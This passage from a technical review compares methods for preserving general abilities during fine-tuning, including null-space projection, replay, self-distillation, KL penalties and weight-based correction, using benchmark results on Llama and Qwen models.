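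Zhai and colleagues tested Nullify on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. When 5% of the questions were to be forgotten, Llama-2-7B's overall utility score was 0.62, the same as that of a model retrained without them. Without the projection, utility was 0.36 at the gentlest correction they report and 0.01 at a stronger one. Utility stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 as the share of directions left unprotected varied from 40% to 90%. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, protecting about 410 directions therefore preserved utility about as well as protecting about 2,460.

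Even the retained questions were not fully protected. The average probability of their correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.86, although the wording of the model's answers hardly changed. When Qwen3-8B had to forget 10% of the questions, the overlap between its answers to the retained questions and the correct answers fell from 0.999 to 0.801.

These experiments cannot show whether a few hundred keep examples would be enough, because Zhai and colleagues did not vary the size of the keep set, and the retain set alone contained 3,600 or 3,800 questions. The utility score covers questions about real authors and world facts as well as the retained questions, but the keep set's general prompts may exercise the same abilities.

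### AlphaEdit's much larger sample

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a model, such as which country a region is in. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) treats a feed-forward layer as a memory in which an input vector, the key, represents a subject and a relation, and the output represents the object. The keys of the facts to preserve form a matrix K₀, and *AlphaEdit* allows only weight changes Δ with ΔK₀ ≈ 0. This is the same constraint as NSPO's, computed in the same way from K₀K₀ᵀ.

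AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, while NSPO uses 1,000 examples. The samples are closer in size than these counts suggest, because each fact supplies one key, while NSPO records an input for every token, which could give it 200,000 vectors. AlphaEdit's sample is still much more diverse, since its vectors come from 100,000 separate facts, and diversity matters more for rare knowledge. AlphaEdit also uses a looser cut-off, treating directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as free, compared with 0.0005 in NSPO, though the two scales need not be comparable.

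Fang, Jiang and colleagues found no loss on six tests of general language ability after making 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. But the model did worse on facts close to the edited ones. When they edited 2,000 facts from the CounterFact benchmark and then asked about different but related subjects, the model preferred the correct answer in 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing. Using 100,000 random facts as reference data therefore did not fully protect facts close to the edited ones. A second benchmark, whose control questions were unrelated to the edits, showed no such decline.

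Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's stability up to 3,000 edits, then tested it up to 10,000. Several of Llama-3-8B's scores declined after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1, and its score on BoolQ fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its refusals also became less well calibrated. GPT-J, an older and weaker model, degraded much less.

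Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may eventually use up the null space, and they stress that the null space's guarantee covers only the fixed sample used to compute it. Leakage through directions just below the cut-off could also build up. Some of the decline may have other causes, because the edited models produced incoherent text that the authors could not fully explain. Edit success also dropped to about 49% at 5,000 edits before recovering in two of the four models.

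### How far the comparison reaches

| Method | Where a small or general sample was enough | Where it was not | Main difference from safety projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Common English abilities, often with a few sequences | Some other languages | Changes are small and have no target |
| Pruning | Commonsense and general English text | Code at high sparsity, Lithuanian | Forced changes are very large |
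| Unlearning | General benchmarks | Topics close to the removed one | Often uses a penalty, not a hard constraint |
| Knowledge editing | General ability for 3,000 edits, with a large sample | Related facts, 10,000 edits | Each update writes separate facts |

Pruning is limited evidence about safety training because safety training usually changes a model much less. The coverage of the sample mattered more as Xu and colleagues removed more of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights. The balanced set kept 4.6 points more total ability than web text when 30% of the weights were removed, 9.6 points more at 40%, 17.2 at 50% and 18.8 at 60%. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) had found web text competitive for code at moderate sparsity. In safety training, the loss in Lithuanian from using an English reference set could therefore be much smaller than 21 points.

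Unlike compression errors, however, safety updates have a target. Even a small change can do considerable harm if it points in the wrong direction, as the large capability losses from ordinary safety fine-tuning show. Unlearning and knowledge editing also have targets, so they are better evidence here than compression. Results from both suggest that general samples protect distant, common abilities fairly well, but that abilities close to the target need examples of their own.

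The methods also differ in how many times they update the weights. Compression changes them once, so its calibration data describe the model as it is just before the change. Safety training takes many steps, so gradients computed at the start go out of date and OGPSA has to refresh them, a need that compression experiments could not have revealed.

Knowledge-editing experiments partly test the effect of repeated updates. If Suresh and Hariharan kept to their usual batches of 100 facts, their 10,000 edits were only 100 updates, close to the 78 steps in OGPSA's DPO runs. Each of those updates stores its whole batch of facts in one step and is probably much larger than a gradient step. But unrelated edits push the weights in different directions and may partly cancel, whereas successive safety steps reinforce the same behaviour. Leakage too small to notice in a short safety run could therefore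 accumulate over thousands of steps.

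## Replay and methods that need no reference set

Besides projection, developers can limit forgetting in safety training with replay, which mixes general examples into the safety data. Other methods penalise departures from the original model, or take the protected directions from its weights, without using general examples.

### OGPSA against 10,000 replayed examples

Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA, which used 400 reference examples, with replay of 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, equal to the number of safety examples. They tested Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised training, with DPO, and with one after the other ("sequential"). The table gives OGPSA's score minus replay's on six tests of general ability, so a negative number means replay did better.

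| Benchmark | Llama, supervised | Llama, DPO | Llama, sequential | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| GPQA | +2.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +11.1 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| MMLU | +3.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | +1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +9.6 | +0.6 | +7.0 |
| HHH | +5.4 | −3.4 | +0.8 | +3.7 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
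| AdvGLUE | +1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 | −2.7 | −2.6 |

Replay outperformed OGPSA in 16 of the 36 comparisons, including five of the six on AdvGLUE. In sequential training of Llama, replay scored 4.05 on SimpleQA against OGPSA's 3.28, or about 175 correct answers against 142. That gap is just under two standard deviations. Both scores are far above the original model's 1.90, so they do not measure preservation alone. OGPSA never trains on its reference examples, and a model learns few facts from refusals, so the score may have risen because the model attempted more questions.

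OGPSA's biggest leads come from supervised training of Qwen, where replay left some scores lower than safety training alone did. GPQA fell from 34.18 with safety training alone to 23.57 with replay, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. IFEval fell from 57.30 to 53.42. This is probably because replay trained Qwen to imitate answers that other models had written, a risk that projection avoids.

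OGPSA scored better than replay in 22 of 24 comparisons on the four safety benchmarks. Replay sometimes cancelled most of the gain from safety training. DPO alone raised Qwen's StrongReject score from 44.83 to 63.60, but DPO with replay raised it only to 46.89. A model that has hardly learned to refuse is less likely to forget other capabilities, so replay's general scores are partly a result of its weak safety training. A fairer test would adjust the share of general examples in replay until both methods produced equally safe models.

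Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared NSPO with BFPO, which trains on both safety and general data. Across two models, NSPO was safer in 13 of 14 comparisons, while BFPO had the higher general score in 10 of 14, usually by less than two points.

More general data does not guarantee better retention either. Sun and colleagues also tested STAIR, a safety method that trains on 20,000 mixed examples. STAIR raised Qwen's SimpleQA score to 4.55 but lowered its IFEval score from 64.33 to 26.99.

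OGPSA cost less than replay in supervised training of Qwen:

| Method | Training time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 1 h 49 min | 3.97 million |
| Replay | 4 h 05 min | 25.21 million |
| OGPSA | 2 h 56 min | 4.39 million |

Most of the saving in tokens comes from using fewer examples. Replaying 400 examples as long as UltraFeedback's would add less than a million tokens over three passes. Sun and colleagues did not test replay with so few examples, and their replay data also lacked the HaluEval examples that OGPSA used. The comparison therefore does not establish that projection makes better use of the same 400 examples than replay does.

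Most of OGPSA's extra 67 minutes probably comes from handling very large gradient vectors at every step, which a better implementation might speed up. The tokens added for its reference gradients would take only about 12 minutes at the speed of ordinary training.

### Why the average gain needs care

Sun and colleagues summarise each method by its "average gain", and OGPSA has the highest in all six settings. Their figures match the mean percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks:

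average gain = (1/10) Σ 100 · (new score − old score) / old score.

Benchmarks with low starting scores dominate this average. OGPSA gains 39.06 in supervised training of Qwen, and 26 of those points come from WildChat, a test of refusing toxic requests, where its score rose from 16.0 to 57.6.

The average can also reverse the ranking on general ability. For sequential training of Llama, the average is 32.98 for OGPSA and 16.82 for replay, but the same calculation on only the six general benchmarks gives 11.9 for OGPSA and 19.6 for replay. Even these numbers depend heavily on SimpleQA, where OGPSA's rise from 1.90 to 3.28 counts five times as much as its fall from 67.28 to 57.67 on IFEval. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

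### Replay and self-distillation against NB-LoRA

Fang and colleagues compared NB-LoRA with replay on models that were learning commonsense tasks and tool use rather than safety. They also tested self-distillation, which needs no reference set. The teacher is a copy of the model with a demonstration of the new task in its prompt. The model being trained generates answers without the demonstration and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so its training text stays close to what it would already generate.

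The table gives average accuracy over nine new tasks, and average accuracy on the original reasoning benchmark after each task.

| Method | 3B model: new tasks | 3B model: reasoning | 1.5B model: new tasks | 1.5B model: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.8% | – | 80.1% |
| Plain LoRA | 84.7% | 13.9% | 79.8% | 16.7% |
| Replay | 84.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Self-distillation | 69.8% | 63.2% | 11.9% | 79.9% |
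| Adam-NSCL | 83.9% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| NB-LoRA | 84.6% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Replay was erratic on the smaller model. Reasoning accuracy stayed at 77.5% after some tasks but fell to 26.2% after training on tool use, which the model also failed to learn. Fang and colleagues say only that the replay buffer was small, so a larger one might have worked better.

Self-distillation preserved reasoning about as well as NB-LoRA. After training on ARC-Challenge with self-distillation, the 3-billion-parameter model also kept most of its accuracy on other benchmarks, scoring 78.4% on GSM8K (84.2% before) and 61.1% on MMLU-STEM (65.9% before). With NB-LoRA, it scored 84.3% and 63.6%. But the model learned much less with self-distillation, reaching 64.3% on ARC-Challenge compared with 82.6% with NB-LoRA, so some of the retention may reflect a smaller change to the model.

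Self-distillation depends on how well the model can follow a demonstration, which explains why it failed on the smaller model. Refusing a request is easier to copy from an example than calling a software tool, so self-distillation might work better for safety training than for tool-use training, though these experiments did not test that.

Adam-NSCL, which trains every parameter and projects at each step, matched NB-LoRA's retention on the larger model, where NB-LoRA ran 6.3 times as fast and used less than half the peak memory.

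### An older projection method in the same setting

Sun and colleagues also ran GPM, the activation-based method from continual learning, on supervised safety training of Qwen.

| Benchmark | Original model | No projection | GPM | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 61.92 | 63.03 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.00 | 73.21 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 3.61 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 86.66 | 87.37 |

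GPM recovered about two thirds of the performance lost on IFEval but almost none of that lost on SimpleQA. The model trained with GPM answered about 46 SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 34 without projection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is surprising, because a method that protects many directions in every layer should cover more than OGPSA's two averaged gradients. One possible reason is that GPM's cut-off was too loose and left too many input directions unprotected. Sun and colleagues do not describe GPM's cut-off or reference data, so the result is weak evidence about activation-based methods in general. NSPO uses a very strict cut-off, but Niu and colleagues did not measure SimpleQA. Running NSPO with OGPSA's reference data would be a better test.

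### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes drift from the original model with a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The developer computes this penalty on the safety prompts, so it needs no reference set.

The penalty also works against the safety training. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time and the trained model 99% of the time. Counting only whether the model refuses, the divergence is

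0.99 · ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54,

so the model pays a penalty for behaving correctly. Meanwhile, the penalty does not measure the model's answers on mathematics or translation. It protects them only if limiting change on harmful prompts also limits change elsewhere.

Niu and colleagues tested this by training with the penalty, without it, and with NSPO's projection in its place. The penalty prevented most of the loss of general ability seen without it, but made the model much less safe. NSPO did well on both. The comparison is weakened by uncertainty about the penalty's strength, β, which is 0.1 in the text but 0.001 in the table of settings. A sweep over β would show whether a better-tuned penalty could match NSPO.

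The penalty was also slower, because it requires running the original model on every answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a training step took 94 seconds without protection, 129 with the penalty and 102 with NSPO. NSPO used about 3 gigabytes more memory.

A simpler option is to average the weights of the original and safety-trained models. When Sun and colleagues did this after supervised training of Qwen, most scores were about halfway between those of the two models. Averaging reversed some of the forgetting, with SimpleQA recovering to 2.24 and AdvGLUE to 73.82, but it also made the model less safe, lowering its StrongReject score from 90.48 to 66.65.

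Limiting the rank of the update did not help. Safety training with LoRA lowered Qwen's IFEval score to 51.39, compared with 57.30 after full training, although LoRA also used a learning rate 100 times as high.

### Protected directions from the weights alone

Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, take the protected directions from the original weights. Their method, SPACE, starts from a fine-tuned model and undoes part of the change without using data or further training.

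1. For each original weight matrix W₀, compute the singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular input directions and the factor, or singular value, by which the matrix amplifies each one.
2. Take the most amplified directions until their squared singular values make up half the total. Put these directions in the columns of V.
3. Replace the fine-tuning change ΔW with ΔW(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

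The layer then processes the part of an input in V as the original model would, and the rest as the fine-tuned model would. For example, let W₀ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. The squared singular values are 9 and 1, so the first input direction alone accounts for more than half of their sum. If ΔW has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), SPACE changes them to (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.4).

Bao and colleagues tested SPACE after fine-tuning on mathematics, code or medicine. After mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B with SPACE outscored the uncorrected model by an average of 2.85 points on six mathematics tests and 2.26 points on six tests in other domains. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 2.41 and 1.52 points. The individual test scores show that some forgetting remained.

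| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: original | Fine-tuned | With SPACE | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Fine-tuned | With SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (training domain) | 39.07 | 49.20 | 53.33 | 28.79 | 44.84 | 49.36 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.50 | 40.80 | 44.80 | 40.33 | 38.05 | 42.03 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.74 | 15.49 | 19.87 | 26.77 | 23.36 | 27.27 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.92 | 8.41 | 12.20 | 28.96 | 26.22 | 28.70 |
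| IFEval | 81.89 | 29.14 | 36.81 | 42.57 | 42.57 | 44.60 |

SPACE reversed most of the small losses in Qwen, but it is only a modest correction where forgetting is severe. In Llama, it recovered 7.7 of the 52.8 points lost on IFEval.

Applying the same constraint during training helped much less. When Bao and colleagues projected the accumulated change after every step, the gains on Qwen2.5-7B shrank to 0.23 points in mathematics and 0.45 outside it. Both versions end with weights that satisfy the constraint exactly, so preserving the principal directions cannot by itself explain SPACE's benefit. Training under the constraint may fit the new data through the remaining directions and disturb other abilities that depend on them. OPLoRA (Xiong and Xie, 2026) may have the same problem because it keeps an adapter orthogonal to the leading singular directions during training, although its constraint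 differs in detail.

MiLoRA, which Fang and colleagues included in their comparison, starts an adapter in the weakest singular directions of the weights but does not keep it there during training. With MiLoRA, average reasoning accuracy was 15.8% on the 3-billion-parameter model, barely above plain LoRA's 13.9%, and 50.9% on the smaller model, where plain LoRA scored 16.7%.

### What the weights reveal about rare skills

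A subspace computed from the weights has no sampling error, so a developer cannot leave Lithuanian unprotected by forgetting to include Lithuanian text. But singular values measure how strongly a layer amplifies a direction, not how often the model uses that direction or for what purpose.

SPACE's formula assumes that a layer's inputs are equally strong in every direction. Among all projections P of a given rank, Bao and colleagues choose the one that minimises ‖W₀ − W₀P‖², the sum of the squared entries of W₀ − W₀P. This sum equals the average squared error in the layer's output if the assumption holds, but the energy of real activations varies by orders of magnitude between directions.

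Suppose a layer amplifies one direction by 10 and another by 0.5. If a rare skill has an input component of 40 along the second direction, that component contributes 20 to the output. A common input with a component of 1 along the first contributes only 10. SPACE would protect the first direction and leave the second unprotected. A single reference example of the rare skill would show that the second direction matters, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

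In one ablation, reverting the change in the weakest directions, again up to half the squared singular values, recovered more ability outside the training domain but gave almost no gain in mathematics. Reaching that share from the weak end takes at least half of all input directions, so this version undoes much more of the fine-tuning. The result therefore does not show that the weakest directions matter more or that rare skills are concentrated there.

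None of the benchmarks used to test SPACE isolates a rare skill, and Bao and colleagues did not apply SPACE to safety training. In safety training, SPACE could also restore the model's willingness to answer harmful requests, which the original weights encode along with useful abilities. This would happen if that willingness depends on strongly amplified directions. With a reference set, the developer at least chooses which behaviour to preserve.
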